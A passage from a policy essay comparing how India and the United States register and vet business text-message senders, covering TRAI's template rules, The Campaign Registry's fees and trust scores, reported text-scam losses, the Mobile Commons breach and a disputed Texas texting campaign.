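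Smaller telemarketers sued, and one of them, Shivtel Communications, told the Delhi High Court in 2021 that scrubbing had cut message volumes by more than 80%. That figure comes from a litigant, and some of the fall was intended, because the rules were meant to stop adverts reaching people who had refused them. But only about 200 million of a billion subscribers had refused adverts. Unless the firms' lists consisted mostly of these people, something else, such as missing templates, must have caused much of the fall.

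Phone companies also complained. Their trade association warned in 2018 that the rules were expensive and that businesses would move to WhatsApp. The expense was real, and the association was still citing "substantial investments" six years later (COAI, 2024). But SMS volumes grew after scrubbing began, so any move to WhatsApp was too small to matter.

Each registered sender is supposed to control the cryptographic keys that authorise its messages, but many small firms could not manage keys, so as a concession telemarketers hold the keys for them. Singanamalla and colleagues warned that an attacker who broke into a telemarketer could send messages in the telemarketer's name, damaging its clients' reputations as well as its own.

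### Registered names in the wrong hands

Singanamalla and colleagues report that, more than a year after name checking began, nobody had filed a complaint citing fraud against a registered sender ID. But soon afterwards, TRAI found that telemarketers were misusing other companies' names and templates because nobody had properly authenticated the registered data. TRAI reported this in *measures to curb misuse of Headers and Content Templates*, an order to the phone companies dated 16 February 2023. It also found that phone companies were still registering look-alike names, and that senders were putting adverts into the blanks in templates registered for other purposes.

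The last of these arises because a template that reads "Dear customer, [gap] [gap]" will match almost anything. TRAI limited templates to two gaps, or three with a recorded reason, and banned adjacent gaps. It also ordered the phone companies to verify every sender ID again within 30 days and every template within 60, and to block any that were not verified.

Many businesses missed the deadlines. *TRAI directs PEs to re-verify message headers and templates within two weeks* describes the extra time TRAI gave banks, insurers and others. In August 2024 TRAI issued a harsher rule. If somebody misuses one of a company's sender names or templates, the phone companies must suspend all of that company's texts, which can resume only after the company has taken legal action (TRAI, 2024). The rule gives businesses a strong reason to watch their names, but it also cuts off victims of misuse from their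 customers.

On 18 November 2025 TRAI required senders to label each gap in their templates by its purpose, for example as a web link or a callback number. The Week's *TRAI mandates 'pre-tagging' of links other 'variables' in content templates* (2025) reports that fraudsters had been inserting harmful links and phone numbers into registered templates, often leading to financial fraud. *TRAI orders telcos to pre-tag variable SMS fields to curb fraud* reports that senders had 60 days to comply, after which phone companies would reject messages that used unlabelled templates.

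The 2018 rules had already required phone companies to identify the type of content in each blank in a template, such as a date, an amount or a recipient's name. Seven years later, TRAI ordered a stricter version of this check, which the scheme was supposed to have had from the start.

A police case suggests that misuse continued after the 60 days ran out. The Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) reports that cyber police in the state of Telangana opened a case against three telemarketing firms in October 2026, after another telemarketer, ValueFirst, complained about them. ValueFirst alleged that the firms had copied the registered names and templates of two financial companies, KFin Technologies and Nariman Finvest, and sent customers malicious short links. It says the messages looked on the ledger as if they had come through a properly registered chain of companies. These are a competitor's allegations,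 and no court has ruled on them.

KFin sends its texts through five authorised telemarketers. On 9 July somebody blacklisted one of its sender IDs without notice, which interrupted its messages to investors. If the allegations are true, KFin had registered everything correctly and still temporarily lost the use of that ID. The fraud would also be harder to detect than a hijacked sender account, because nobody would have needed to log in as KFin.

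### The SIM card route

The resale that police have documented mostly involves SIM cards, which let a fraudster avoid sender IDs and templates. In December 2025 the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), India's federal police agency, broke up a network that had obtained about 21,000 SIM cards in breach of the rules. Lokmat Times' *CBI nets 3 cyber fraudsters supplying SIM cards for phishing SMS* reports that the group controlled the cards through an online platform and used them to send bulk texts offering fake loans and investments. In January the CBI arrested an area sales manager at a phone company, who is accused of helping to issue the cards (Sharma, 2026, *CBI Arrests Telecom Firm’s Area Sales Manager Under Operation Chakra-V*).

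A case before the Delhi High Court (2026) involves a company that obtained 7,721 SIM connections from Vodafone Idea in 2024 and 2025. Investigators allege that callers used them to pose as police officers and TRAI officials. The public filed 210 complaints about 189 of the numbers through a government portal, and reports of financial fraud linked six numbers to losses of nearly 100,000 rupees.

Airtel, one of the largest phone companies, told TRAI much the same about advertising. It complained in its *Response to CP on Review of the Telecom Commercial Communications Customer Preference* (2024) that some telemarketers use ordinary ten-digit numbers to stay outside the system.

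### Complaints before and after

Before the ledger, Indians filed about 40,000 complaints a month about unwanted calls and texts, and phone companies had disconnected about 1.4 million numbers in all. Singanamalla and colleagues found that complaints against registered telemarketers fell from 2.39 per million texts sent in mid-2019 to 1.13 after scrubbing began, a drop of 53%. Complaints against unregistered telemarketers rose to 4.82 per million, so registered senders accounted for only about a fifth of complaints, and total complaints kept rising.

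This looks like spam moving to senders who passed as ordinary phone users, which is how Singanamalla and colleagues interpret it. But some of the rise must have come from subscribers becoming more willing to complain. The records for mid-2019 to mid-2020 are missing, so the fall cannot be dated to the month when name checking began. Most complaints are about unwanted advertising, so they are weak evidence about fraud.

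Recent official figures cover calls and texts together. The table combines figures from ANI's report, Prokerala's *Govt takes action against 183,000 telecom resources, blacklists 263 senders* (2026), Prokerala's *Govt takes action against over 1.24 lakh telecom resources in Q3* (2026) and Mehta's *TRAI cracks down on spam calls* (2026).

| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 1,085,000 | 1,529,000 |
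| Complaints per million calls | 1.5 | 2.14 |
| Lines barred for 15 days | about 137,000 | 110,325 |
| Lines disconnected for a year | about 46,000 | 13,777 |
| Senders blacklisted | 263 | 374 |

Complaints rose by 41% between the two quarters, while the number of lines barred or disconnected fell by about a third. Even the lower complaint figure is about nine times the old monthly average, but this does not mean that spam has grown ninefold. Around nine in ten complaints now come through TRAI's phone app, which makes complaining easy, and the phone companies began warning suspected spammers during the first of the two quarters. They sent 243,000 warnings in the first week and 4.59 million in the following quarter. The labelling order of November 2025 was also in force by then, but its effect cannot be isolated from these totals.

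Texts are probably now the smaller part of the problem. Between April and June, the phone companies' AI systems flagged 22.99 billion calls and 1.44 billion texts as suspected spam, so texts made up about 6% of the total. TRAI's latest amendments, in September 2026, dealt largely with calls. Prokerala's *TRAI tightens spam rules, mandates pre-declaration for robocalls* (2026) lists a charge on automated calls and a duty to declare them in advance. Under the amendments, phone companies will also share lists of numbers likely to be sending spam, according to Deccan Chronicle's *TRAI Tightens Anti-Spam Rules, Brings AI-based Detection, Automated Calls Under Framework* (2026).

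Unlike Singapore's police statistics, none of these figures counts fraud victims. TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, said in December 2026 that cybercrime and financial fraud are outside the regulator's remit (Mohan, 2026, *Addressing cybercrime, financial fraud beyond TRAI's scope*). This is an odd position for the body that runs the most elaborate check on fraudulent texts anywhere, and it means nobody has published the victim counts that would show whether the check works.

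### Did checking the wording stop more fraud?

In principle, registering templates should have made a hijacked company messaging account less useful to fraudsters. Singapore's registry doesn't limit what a thief who takes over an account can write, but in India the thief can send only registered wording. A template such as "Rs [amount] debited from account ending [digits]" is of little use to a fraudster because it has no room for a link or a phone number.

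The protection disappears if a template has a gap for a link, and many businesses want one. A parcel company's genuine message with a fraudulent address in the gap is more convincing than a message the fraudster wrote. Labeling the gaps helps only if the phone company also checks that the link belongs to the sender, because the label "web link" applies equally to a fraudulent link.

The Telechain figures provide little evidence that template checking reduced fraud. Phone companies enforced only name checking for the first six months. If there really were no fraud complaints against registered names from the start of that period, name checking had already stopped the fraud and template checking had none left to stop. If fraud was going unreported, as TRAI's 2023 findings suggest, it was getting through both checks, though template checking may still have stopped some.

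I think template checking mostly reduced unwanted advertising, and that most of the scheme's effect on fraud came from checking names, including rejecting look-alikes. Preventing the misuse that TRAI and the police describe required better proof of who was submitting each message, which is also an identity check. Template checking also caused a lot of disruption, including the loss of half the country's business texts on its first day.

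Template checking would be even weaker for AI agents, which decide most of what they do as they run. A registry could set some limits, such as a maximum payment or a list of permitted websites. These limits would work like the debit alert template that has no room for a link, and they would protect people only as long as operators did not need exceptions.

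## United States: how business texters are checked, scored and charged

In the United States the phone companies wrote the rules, whereas in Singapore and India governments or their regulators did. AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon require a business that texts customers from an ordinary ten-digit number to register with The Campaign Registry, a private company. The industry calls this traffic 10DLC, short for "ten-digit long code". A dentist's reminder from a local-looking number is a typical example.

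No federal law requires these checks, scores or charges. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, makes companies that carry phone calls verify who their customers are. It has only encouraged such checks for texts, as the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) explains. In 2018 the FCC classified texting as an information service, so phone companies did not have to carry every lawful text as they must carry calls. They could therefore set their own conditions and refuse texts from unregistered senders, and messaging providers had to pass the registration requirement on to their customers.

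The government also has less power over companies that carry texts than over those that carry calls. The FCC keeps a public database of companies that carry calls but has none for texts. Phone companies must refuse calls from any company the FCC removes from the database, and in August 2025 it removed about 1,400.

Before registration became compulsory, the providers' own checks were weak. Tang, Mi and colleagues (2022), in *Clues in Tweets*, sent 150 spam messages, half adverts and half frauds, to their own phones through three bulk-text services that had agreed to the test. Twilio blocked 6%, ClickSend 12% and TextMagic 17%. Even these rates may be too high, because messages lost to network faults counted as blocked. ClickSend and TextMagic also let new users send free trial texts after giving only an email address or phone number, while Twilio required a $20 deposit before they could text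 strangers.

Stricter filtering would have blocked genuine messages. When Tang and colleagues ran the same spam through Perspective, a text-moderation tool, it caught 95%, but it also flagged 103 of 124 genuine messages, including login codes and delivery notices. No phone company could use a filter like that, which is probably the best argument for checking who the sender is instead.

### What a business has to show

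Registration has two stages, and a business usually completes both through its messaging provider. In the first, it gives its legal name, address and federal tax number (EIN), and The Campaign Registry tries to verify them. The industry calls a business that has completed this stage a brand.

In the second stage the business registers a campaign, meaning one purpose for its texts, such as appointment reminders or marketing. It describes the purpose, explains how customers agree to receive the texts and supplies sample messages. It then attaches the phone numbers it will use, a step that Twilio's *A2P 10DLC registration overview* counts as a third stage. If a software firm sends texts for hundreds of dental offices, each office needs its own brand and campaign, according to Bandwidth's *T-Mobile 10DLC*, a provider's summary of T-Mobile's rules.

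Federal law generally bans automated texts to mobile phones without consent. In its guidance for senders that want more than 49 numbers on one campaign, Bandwidth lists "Consumer can opt-in via SMS" as a bad explanation of how customers consent. A good explanation names the keyword that customers text to subscribe and says how they can get help or unsubscribe.

A fraudster can write that explanation too. The sample messages also do not limit what a sender texts later, because US phone companies, unlike India's, do not compare later texts with them. The second stage is therefore good at catching careless applicants, and it gives the phone companies a written promise to cite against a sender who breaks it.

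### Reviews, rejections and blocked texts

Since January 2023, human reviewers have checked new campaigns. Twilio says its own staff and an outside firm do the checking, and attributes longer waits to these reviews. HighLevel, which sells marketing software to agencies, tells its customers that every provider must review campaigns manually to reduce spam and fraud.

Many of the reasons for rejection are drafting problems. Bandwidth's *10DLC registration guide* (2026) advises applicants to give the company's name and clear opt-out wording in the first text of a campaign, and to include terms and conditions and a privacy policy. A clinic that copies its reminders from an old system could easily miss all of these. Other applicants cannot fix the problem by redrafting because they are rejected for what they sell. T-Mobile requires the content of texts to be legal federally and in all 50 states.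 This rule has little to do with fraud, but it excludes cannabis shops even if they hold a state licence.

Several providers list a fee for resubmitting a rejected application, which suggests that rejections are common. This is better evidence than the high rejection rates that companies selling help with registration often advertise. Those companies profit from worried customers and see only the applications that reach them, so their percentages are a poor guide to an ordinary clinic's chances.

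Waiting times vary. Twilio quoted 10 to 15 days for campaign reviews on a help page it retired in early 2024. *10DLC registration process*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, says the registry approves most campaigns instantly but a response can take up to four weeks. Amazon may be counting only the registry's own step, while Twilio may also be counting the human review. A business that wants to text customers within a week probably can't rely on being approved in time.

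Texts from unregistered ten-digit numbers do not arrive. Twilio began blocking some in July 2023 and all of them after 31 August, and it charges for the messages it blocks. Blocking is harsher than Singapore's warning label. A US business can instead text from a toll-free number, for which Twilio runs a separate and usually quicker check, or from a short code, the five- or six-digit number that large brands use.

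### A small sender's first year

The first-year totals below are for one campaign and use Twilio's published fees. They exclude the charges for sending texts and the phone companies' surcharge on each one.

| Route | Business check | Campaign review | Monthly fees over a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume business, cheapest campaign | $4 | $15 | $18 | $37 |
| Sole trader without a tax number | $4 | $15 | $24 | $43 |
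| Low-volume business, dearest campaign | $4 | $15 | $120 | $139 |
| Business that also buys a trust score, dearest campaign | $44 | $15 | $120 | $179 |

These prices were still close to correct in 2026. Bandwidth's February 2026 price list gives $4 for the business check, while SkySwitch's *10DLC Registration Fees and Non-Compliance Fines* gives $4.50. The $4.50 figure is probably newer, because the registry raised its fees in August 2025 and Level Up Pipeline's *Release Note* (2025) shows a rise of 55 cents, including that reseller's mark-up. The difference changes the totals by 50 cents. Convey, another provider, still listed $15 for a campaign review in January 2026. Insurance agents and franchises pay $30 a month, which brings their first year to $379.

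The cheapest way to register in the United States costs about a fifteenth of what Singapore charges for one sender name in the first year, and a business does not have to pay for a local subsidiary. For a clinic that sends only 1,000 reminders a year, registration adds less than 4 cents to the cost of each.

Mistakes can cost more than registration does. SkySwitch says the $15 review fee applies again each time a campaign is rejected or resubmitted, so a clinic that needs three attempts would pay $67 instead of $37. T-Mobile also charges $250 for a campaign that has had no phone number attached for two months. A volunteer group that registers but gives up before attaching a number could therefore owe nearly seven times the cost of the cheapest first year.

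Resellers add their own margins. MCN Online, a small provider, charges $19 to register and $1.50 a month, or $37 for the first year, according to its form *MCN SMS Text Messaging Campaign Registration / 10DLC*. CallHarbor, a business phone company, charged $50 to register in 2024, which made the first year $68. Small firms are the most likely to pay a margin like this, since they buy texting as part of another service and seldom compare prices.

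As in Singapore, the fees would do little to deter a fraudster. The FCC's *Targeting and Eliminating Unlawful Text Messages* (2022) put the median loss in a text scam at $800 in 2020, so the money from one typical victim would cover the cheapest registration more than twenty times over. T-Mobile's penalties are larger, at $2,000 for each phishing violation and $10,000 for the third and each later time it has to report the same sender's content. T-Mobile bills the provider, which passes the charge on to the sender. A fraudster will presumably have disappeared by then, leaving the provider to pay, so the provider has good reason to screen its customers.

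### Trust scores and daily limits

A trust score from 0 to 100 sets how many texts a registered US business may send. Firms that work with the registry, including Aegis Mobile and WMC, assign the scores, according to the messaging provider Vonage. T-Mobile uses the score to set a daily limit on texts to its own customers. The figures below come from Bandwidth and from Twilio's *T-Mobile Daily Message Limits for Long Code Messaging with A2P 10DLC*.

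| Sender | Texts a day to T-Mobile customers |
|---|---|
| Sole trader without a tax number | 1,000 |
| Low-volume business with no score | 2,000 |
| Score of 1 to 24 | 2,000 |
| Score of 25 to 49 | 10,000 |
| Score of 50 to 74 | 40,000 |
| Score of 75 to 100 | 200,000 |
| Company in the Russell 3000, no score needed | 200,000 |
| Verified government body | no limit |

The Russell 3000 is an index of roughly the 3,000 largest companies on US stock markets. Its members start with a texting limit 100 times that of an unscored business, without having to buy a score.

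A low limit protects people in the days before anybody notices a fraud. If a phone company removed a fraudulent sender after three days, that sender could have reached 6,000 T-Mobile customers at the lowest tier and 600,000 at the highest. T-Mobile also allows only 49 numbers on a campaign without special approval, to stop senders from spreading messages across so many numbers that no single one looks busy. The argument for favouring listed companies is that they are easy to trace and have a lot to lose, but a fraudster who managed to register under a listed company's name would also get its limit of 200,000 texts a day.

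Most small senders will never notice T-Mobile's limit of 2,000 texts a day. If a third of a business's customers use T-Mobile, the business can text about 6,000 people a day across all networks. Twilio also draws the line between its low-volume and standard routes at 6,000. But T-Mobile counts in segments of up to 160 characters, so a longer message uses up the allowance at least twice as fast. All campaigns and providers under one tax number share the allowance, and T-Mobile rejects anything beyond it until midnight Pacific time. If a food bank with 15,000 people on its list closed early for snow, it could not text all of them that afternoon.

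To get a higher limit, the food bank would have to pay for outside vetting, which the registry prices at $41.50. The vetting produces a score, and a score below 25 would leave the limit unchanged. Messaging providers, which see many scores, say that smaller organisations generally score lower, but published scores broken down by size would be much stronger evidence. If the providers are right, the organisations with the most to gain from vetting are the least likely to benefit. Even businesses with top scores need a special review to go beyond 200,000 a day. The review costs $500 and takes about two months.

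T-Mobile exempts political campaigns from its daily limit if they have passed a separate identity check, so a candidate for town council can text more people in a day than the food bank can. Registered charities, schools and emergency services can apply for reduced prices, but T-Mobile decides each case at its discretion, reviews the discounts every year and can withdraw them at any time.

The two cheap routes also have limits. The low-volume route skips scoring and fixes the limit at 2,000. The sole-trader route is for people without a business tax number, and allows one campaign, one phone number and 15 texts a minute on T-Mobile. At that speed, 1,000 reminders take a little over an hour. These limits seem adequate for a hairdresser or a student project. The scheme is hardest on unlisted organisations that have thousands of contacts and occasionally need to text them all at once.

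### Who owns the registry

The Campaign Registry belongs to Tata Communications, an Indian telecoms group that also sells business messaging. In October 2023, Tata Communications completed its purchase of the registry's parent company, Kaleyra, a messaging provider founded in Italy, for about $100 million in cash plus Kaleyra's debts. Commsrisk, a news site about telecoms fraud, described Kaleyra that year as the registry's sole owner. In its accounts for the year to March 2026, Tata Communications says a wholly owned indirect subsidiary runs the registry's business.

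US providers therefore have to send details of their clients and campaigns to a company whose owner competes with them, the same problem India's small telemarketers faced with scrubbing. Quayle (2024), in *Tata Communications / Kaleyra are at it again, using the TCR mailing list*, published a sales email that a Tata Communications/Kaleyra employee had sent to a competing provider. It offered cheaper texting through direct connections to the three big networks and added, "We also own the 10DLC Campaign Registry". Quayle accuses the sales team of using the registry's mailing list. The email does not prove this, but it does show the employee using ownership of the registry as a selling point.

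The registry is also very profitable. According to Tata Communications' *Outcome of Board Meeting held on April 22, 2026* (2026), it made a profit of 4.23 billion rupees before interest and central costs on revenue of 8.44 billion rupees (roughly 95 million US dollars) in the year to March 2026. That is a 50% margin, compared with 5.5% at the group's much larger data business. The registry accounted for 3.4% of the group's revenue and about 21% of the profit from the group's business segments. Its revenue rose 29% from the previous year, but its profit fell 5%.

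A margin like that suggests that senders pay much more for registration than it costs to run. They can't switch to a cheaper registry, because the phone companies recognise only this one for ten-digit numbers. Each sender pays little, which may be why few complain. The registry earns monthly fees from every live campaign, so it has an incentive to list more campaigns whether or not they are honest.

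Critics in the industry have focused on the registry's foreign ownership rather than its conflict of interest, which would be the same under an American owner. The National Law Review reports that one company argued that the registry's past and present owners in China, Italy and India made it a threat to national security, and that the registry called this "nonsense" and "xenophobic". The company was not a neutral critic, because it wanted to buy the registry.

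### Losses to text scams

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, collects reports from people who lost money to scams that began with a text. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists the yearly totals.

| Year | Reported losses | Change on the year before | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $86 million | – | |
| 2021 | $131 million | +52% | |
| 2022 | $327 million | +150% | |
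| 2023 | $373 million | +14% | Human review from January, full blocking by Twilio after August |
| 2024 | $470 million | +26% | First full year of blocking |

Losses were highest in the first full year of blocking. But they grew more slowly after 2022, and the FTC's *Top text scams of 2024* (2025) notes that reports fell even as losses rose. Registration might produce that pattern if it reduced crude bulk spam while the more profitable scams moved to other routes. Scammers may also have turned to schemes that take more from each victim, such as fake job offers, a shift that would have happened with or without a registry.

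Reported losses to text scams rose 44% from 2022 to 2024, while reported losses to all fraud rose 42%, from about $8.8 billion to $12.5 billion. By this measure, texting got no safer relative to other channels, unlike in Singapore. The comparison is limited evidence, since the FTC warns that most victims never report, and its totals don't show whether that share changed.

Texts were the most common way for scammers to reach people in 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. In 2024 they had ranked third, behind email and phone calls. Reports of scammers posing as government agencies rose 40% in 2025 (FTC, 2026), partly because of fake demands for unpaid road tolls.

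Some of that increase comes from better counting. Toll scams mostly arrive by text, and by the summer of 2025 the FTC had added about 40 new sources of toll-scam reports, covering 30 states (*Consumer Sentinel Network News*, 2025). But texts also rose from 9.8% of the reports published by the Better Business Bureau in 2024 to 14.9% in 2025, according to Greenwich Free Press' *BBB Report Highlights Riskiest Scams and Growing Fraud Trends*. The Bureau is a non-profit that runs its own scam-reporting site. The rise therefore looks real, though smaller than the FTC's ranking suggests. Even so, people reported losing much more money to scams on Facebook alone in 2025 than to text scams, according to the FTC.

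Message counts provide no better support for the scheme. The Congressional Research Service reports that automated texts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023, four months after Twilio's full block. That total is poor evidence about fraud because it includes lawful texts and December is a busy month for shops. The phone companies could provide much better evidence from the spam texts that customers report by forwarding them to 7726. Complaints per million registered texts, before and after 2023, would show whether registered senders were sending proportionally less spam. The Telechain researchers calculated a similar rate for India.

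Registered providers still carry unwanted texts. *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers created profiles and entered them on websites that collect sales leads. The profiles received 674 texts from 188 numbers, and two large providers, Sinch and Twilio, carried about 59% of the texts. Profiles that received any texts got 17 on average. Some of the wording looked designed to mislead, such as an invitation to reply "End" if already insured, which probably does not count as a valid way to opt out. Registration should have identified these senders, and they may well have had some form of legal consent, but their texts were still unwanted.

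### Scams the registry never sees

The registry covers texts that a business sends through a messaging provider to a phone company. Many of the unpaid-toll scams are sent another way. As in Singapore, a scammer can open a personal Apple account with only an email address and send iMessages, which the phone company carries as encrypted internet data. RCS, the newer standard behind Google's messaging app, works in much the same way. No provider demands a registration number, no one reviews a campaign, and the phone company can't count the messages against a daily limit.

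Federal rules have the same gap. The FCC's definition of a text message excludes messages sent over the internet between two users of the same service. Phone companies must block texts from certain numbers that should never send any, but the Congressional Research Service notes that this duty does not cover iMessage, WhatsApp or RCS.

British evidence suggests that scammers use this route heavily. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) analysed messages that people in the UK had forwarded to their phone companies as spam, and found 875 email addresses that had sent fake parcel notices. An ordinary text comes from a number or a short name, so an email address is a sign of iMessage. The study also found a campaign by "darcula", a known operation that sends scam messages by iMessage and RCS. Because the reporting service was built for ordinary texts, it probably undercounts iMessage and RCS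 scams.

Scammers can also text people without registering. A SIM farm is a rack of devices holding many SIM cards, each of which looks to the phone company like one person with a phone. An "SMS blaster" imitates a mobile mast and sends texts straight to nearby phones, bypassing the phone company's filters. Georgetown Law lists both among scammers' tools.

The FCC suspected this kind of displacement before registration was enforced. In 2022 it suggested that illegal texts might be increasing because its work against illegal calls had pushed scammers towards texting. It gave no estimate, and nobody can calculate one from the FTC's totals, because a victim who receives an iMessage in the same app as ordinary texts will probably report it as a text. Part of the $470 million therefore came through channels that registration could not have covered.

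The US scheme also helps recipients less than Singapore's does, because American businesses text from numbers, not names. A pharmacy's approved reminder and a scam from a prepaid phone both come from ten-digit numbers, and the recipient cannot see which sender the registry has checked.

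## Fraud sent through approved senders: the Mobile Commons breach

Some scam texts come from senders that have passed every check. On the evening of 10 November 2025, an intruder broke into Mobile Commons, a messaging provider that sends alerts and fundraising appeals for American governments, charities and campaign groups. The intruder used its platform to text the clients' subscribers. NBC News examined scam texts from numbers belonging to three clients: New York State, Catholic Relief Services, and Fight for a Union, a group that had helped promote the "No Kings" protests (*Hackers breach texting service used by New York state*, 2025).

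### Four hours on the platform

Mobile Commons believes the intruder tricked somebody into giving up access, through a targeted phishing message or a similar method. It later told one client that the intruder had used an administrator's login with access to several clients' accounts, according to The NonProfit Times' *Text Phishing Scam Hits As GivingTuesday Approached*. The intruder was on the platform for about four hours before the company cut off access at 12:10 a.m.

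The texts were a common type of scam. They mentioned a transaction that had never happened, or a donation that had not gone through, and asked the reader to call a toll-free 888 number, where a recording asked for credit card details. Nobody has established whether anyone lost money.

New York's technology office told NBC News that about 160,000 of the state's roughly 188,000 text subscribers (85%) received the scam. Mobile Commons said only "a limited number" of the messages reached subscribers, which is hard to reconcile with the state's figure. Other clients were probably affected too, since The NonProfit Times spoke to fundraisers at schools and charities, and one organisation put its count in the tens of thousands.

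### Why registration did not help

The scam texts came from short codes, which have a separate registry from ten-digit numbers. Each phone company decides for itself which short-code programmes to accept. Senders that pass this review can text hundreds of thousands of people in a burst without the phone companies treating the messages as spam.

On the night of the breach, it was still true that New York State owned its number, that its subscribers had asked for its texts, and that the industry had vetted Mobile Commons. But the approval process had established facts about the number's owner, and the phone companies had no way to see that somebody else was writing the messages. Recipients couldn't tell either, because the scam appeared in the same thread as the genuine alerts. The fraudsters who targeted OCBC's customers in Singapore had to forge the bank's name to get their texts into the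 same thread as its real ones. A register can stop that kind of forgery, but the New York fraudsters did not forge anything.

India's template check might have stopped more of these messages. New York would have had little reason to register a template about a failed transaction, so the phone companies would have rejected the scam. But a charity might have a genuine template for a failed donation, with a blank where scammers could put their own phone number.

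The volume of messages was a clearer warning sign. An industry source told NBC News that one large phone company had carried more than 70,000 texts from the three organisations that Monday, most of them from Fight for a Union's number. More than 10,000 in a day was rare. A cap based on each sender's usual traffic would have stopped most of them. But a state alert service exists to send sudden bursts, and a hard cap would also stop a flood warning. Holding an unusual burst until a second person at the organisation approves it outside the platform would be safer, though it would delay a real emergency alert by a few minutes.

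### Stopping the messages, and the cost to clients

Mobile Commons itself ended the attack. It disabled the stolen login, logged every user out of the platform, and made administrators with wide access change their passwords. Logging everyone out matters because an intruder who is already logged in can otherwise keep using the platform after the password changes.

Despite these steps, the company detected another attack on the afternoon of 13 November and says it stopped the attack at once. A fundraising executive told The NonProfit Times that the platform queued another fraudulent text when Mobile Commons turned it back on for one client that week. The company then locked everyone out. *New Yorkers Targeted with Scam SMS from Official Numbers* (Stahie, 2025) quotes the company's status page, which showed that clients could log in again by 17 November but still could not send texts in the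 United States.

The shutdown therefore affected every American client, including those whose numbers the intruder had never used. Mobile Commons lists 245 clients in four countries, among them Princeton University and the National Audubon Society. New York State had to find another way to send any alert it would normally have sent through the platform that week.

Charities' losses were more predictable because GivingTuesday, a day of online fundraising, fell on 2 December. M+R Benchmarks, an annual survey of non-profits, reports that fundraising texts raise about $92 for every 1,000 sent. At that rate, a charity with 20,000 subscribers that had planned three appeals would have lost about $5,500, less whatever it could raise by email.

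One fundraiser was considering moving to another provider, with a new short code or a ten-digit number. A new number would need its own approval, which might take longer than the roughly two weeks left before GivingTuesday. A charity that had done nothing wrong might have had to apply for approval again because a thief had misused its first one. Its supporters would also have started receiving appeals from an unfamiliar number just after a scam.

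### Registering under someone else's identity

A fraudster who cannot steal an approved account may try to get one approved in another organisation's name. The basic US check on an organisation that texts from ten-digit numbers matches its tax number to its legal name, and for some organisations both are easy to find. Listed companies print their tax numbers on the front of their annual reports, and most American charities' tax returns are public.

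The Campaign Registry's *Authentication+ is Here* (2024) announced an extra check for companies listed on a stock exchange, in force from 17 October 2024. The messaging provider must now supply the work email address of somebody at the company. The Campaign Registry's *Authentication+ Product/Technical Specifications Document* (2024) describes what happens next:

1. The registry rejects free email accounts and shared addresses that begin with words like "sales" or "support".
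2. It matches the tax number to the legal name.
3. It checks that the email address belongs to the company, sometimes by hand.
4. It emails a link and a PIN to that address, and the employee confirms by entering a name, a job title and the PIN.

The company cannot register a new campaign until the employee has done this. The link expires after seven days, and after 30 days the provider has to submit the company again.

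The emailed PIN stops an impostor who knows a company's public details but cannot read its email, which is probably the most common kind. It also alerts the company, since a real employee receives a message about a registration that the company never requested. An inattentive employee could still approve the impostor's registration. Zoho's *Attention*, a notice from a marketing-software company to its customers, explains that the PIN is filled in automatically from the email, so the employee has little to do except click and type a name.

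The rules were more lenient for companies already on the list. Their existing campaigns kept running and could add phone numbers without confirmation, and as of November 2024 the registry had set no deadline for them to comply. An impostor who had registered as a listed company before October 2024 could have kept texting, and even added numbers, without receiving the email. Zoho told customers that existing listed companies had to confirm by 7 August 2025, but also that the registry had yet to announce a deadline.

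From that date the registry extended the check to newly registered non-profits and began charging $12.50 for it. If the charge comes on top of the ordinary $4.50 registration fee, the minimum cost of a small charity's first year of texting rises from about $37.50 to $50. The email rule may be the bigger obstacle, because the address has to match the organisation's own web domain. A food bank run by volunteers with free email accounts must first buy a domain and set up email on it, which a national charity has already done.

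The check still did not cover private companies after August 2025, although the registry planned to add other kinds of sender. That left most small businesses open to impersonation. A fraudster who finds it too hard to register as a bank can register as a dentist, with a lower daily limit but a name that local patients recognise. A fraudster with a shell company doesn't need to impersonate anyone, because the company has its own tax number and can buy a domain for a few dollars. The check also happens only at registration, so it would not stop someone from using a login stolen afterwards, or from copying registered names and templates, as alleged in India.

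### The Texas texts

A dispute in Texas shows that it can be hard to identify who sent a text even when its route is known. On 12 and 13 October 2026, less than a week before early voting began in the midterm elections, Texans received texts from at least three numbers advertising guides such as "bathrooms and beyond for trans kids at school". The texts linked to the website of the Transgender Education Network of Texas (TENT), an advocacy group. TENT said it had not sent them and did not know who had, as Runnels (2026) reported in *Texas trans rights group says it didn’t send disputed texts*. TENT described an onslaught of hate and threats. Several recipients said online that the texts seemed to have gone to Republicans and their friends.

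The links in these texts led to TENT's real website, so a filter looking for malicious links would have found none. The texts were not an attempt to steal money, and TENT believes the sender wanted to agitate voters and damage its reputation. On 14 October, TENT demanded that two messaging companies, Peerless Network and Infobip, stop the campaign, according to The Advocate's *Texas trans rights group says text message impersonation campaign sparked hate* (2026). It then asked a court to order them to identify their customer.

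Infobip answered under oath on 28 October that two of the numbers belonged to a single customer. A judge made part of its evidence public the next day. Infobip named the "Republican Women Caucus Fund" and an individual, but gave no other details about the individual. Harris (2026) reported in *Deposition Ties National GOP Women's Group to Transgender Youth Texts* that the Republican Women's Caucus Fund denied authorising, funding or taking part in the texts and said it was pursuing legal remedies. On 1 November a lawyer for the fund said that Infobip had identified a phone number for the fund and that it was not clear why.

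The public record does not show whether anyone had registered the campaign. The Dispute Index's *Texas transgender texts* (2026), a summary of the court papers, lists the "campaign registrant" among the details Infobip at first gave in confidence. That suggests a registration existed, but the phrase may come from the question TENT's lawyers asked. If the texts came from ordinary ten-digit numbers, the sender would probably have needed to register for them to be delivered.

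Even a complete registration might not resolve the dispute, because the registry entry could look the same whether the fund sent the texts despite its denial, somebody gave Infobip the fund's details, or Infobip's records are wrong. An emailed confirmation would be more useful evidence because it shows who approved the registration, at which address, and when.

TENT needed court orders to get a name, which was published 17 days after the first texts. That was five days before election day, after more than a week of early voting. A registry that holds a sender's name from the start is still of little use to the victim if only phone companies and regulators can consult it.

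### How often approved senders send fraud

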